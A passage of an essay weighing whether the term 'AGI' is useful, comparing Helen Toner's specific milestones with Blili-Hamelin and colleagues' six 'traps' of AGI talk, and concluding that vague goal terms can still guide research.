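For the second purpose, she suggests "AI that's far more capable than what we have today" or, for a single word, "superintelligence". She concedes that superintelligence is fuzzy too, but thinks it is still far enough away that this doesn't matter. A reader commented that people have already started to define "superintelligence" in odd and misleading ways. Toner also likes vivid descriptions, such as a civilisation whose energy output grows tenfold every year.

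Her milestones are clearly better than "AGI" for making forecasts. A person can believe that AI will soon automate AI research yet depend on human factory workers for decades, and the term "AGI" hides that difference. But the milestones need definitions as well. "Fully automated" might mean that no person *needs* to help with AI research or that no person *does*, and "as adaptable as humans" still leaves open which humans and which tasks.

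A broad term is also convenient for someone who doesn't know which milestone will come first. A government that wants to prepare for very capable AI may have reason to worry about all four milestones, and needs a name for the subject. Toner accepts vagueness in "AGI-pilled", and the title of a conference or government department can be vague for the same reason, since it makes no claim that could be true or false. Someone making a prediction should name a specific milestone instead.

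Blili-Hamelin and colleagues instead want researchers to stop treating AGI as the main goal of their field, and they name six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. Besides the illusion of consensus, these are bad science, the pretence that goals are free of values, goals adopted through luck or financial incentives, "generality debt" and the exclusion of other disciplines and communities. Generality debt means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for, much as programmers put off tidying their code and make more work for themselves later. They recommend many specific goals in place of one, several competing approaches to each, and a wider group of people choosing the goals.

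Their case rests partly on the history of AI. For decades researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind current systems, for reasons that turned out to be poor, while industry invested in a different approach. A field that commits itself to one goal could make a similar mistake.

This is a good argument for pursuing several goals, but it doesn't require anyone to stop using the term "AGI". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to disputed concepts as such. They cite privacy scholarship in which disagreement about the concept is considered desirable because it lets the concept adapt as technology changes. They also acknowledge that some researchers who do want to build AGI, including those behind Google DeepMind's levels, discuss the disagreements openly and so avoid the illusion of consensus. If the field does need a single goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human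 beings", which is at least as vague as AGI. Presumably they think a vague goal can still point researchers in a good direction, and people who want to keep "AGI" can say the same about theirs. The two sides would then disagree about which direction is better, and a definition of AGI won't settle that.
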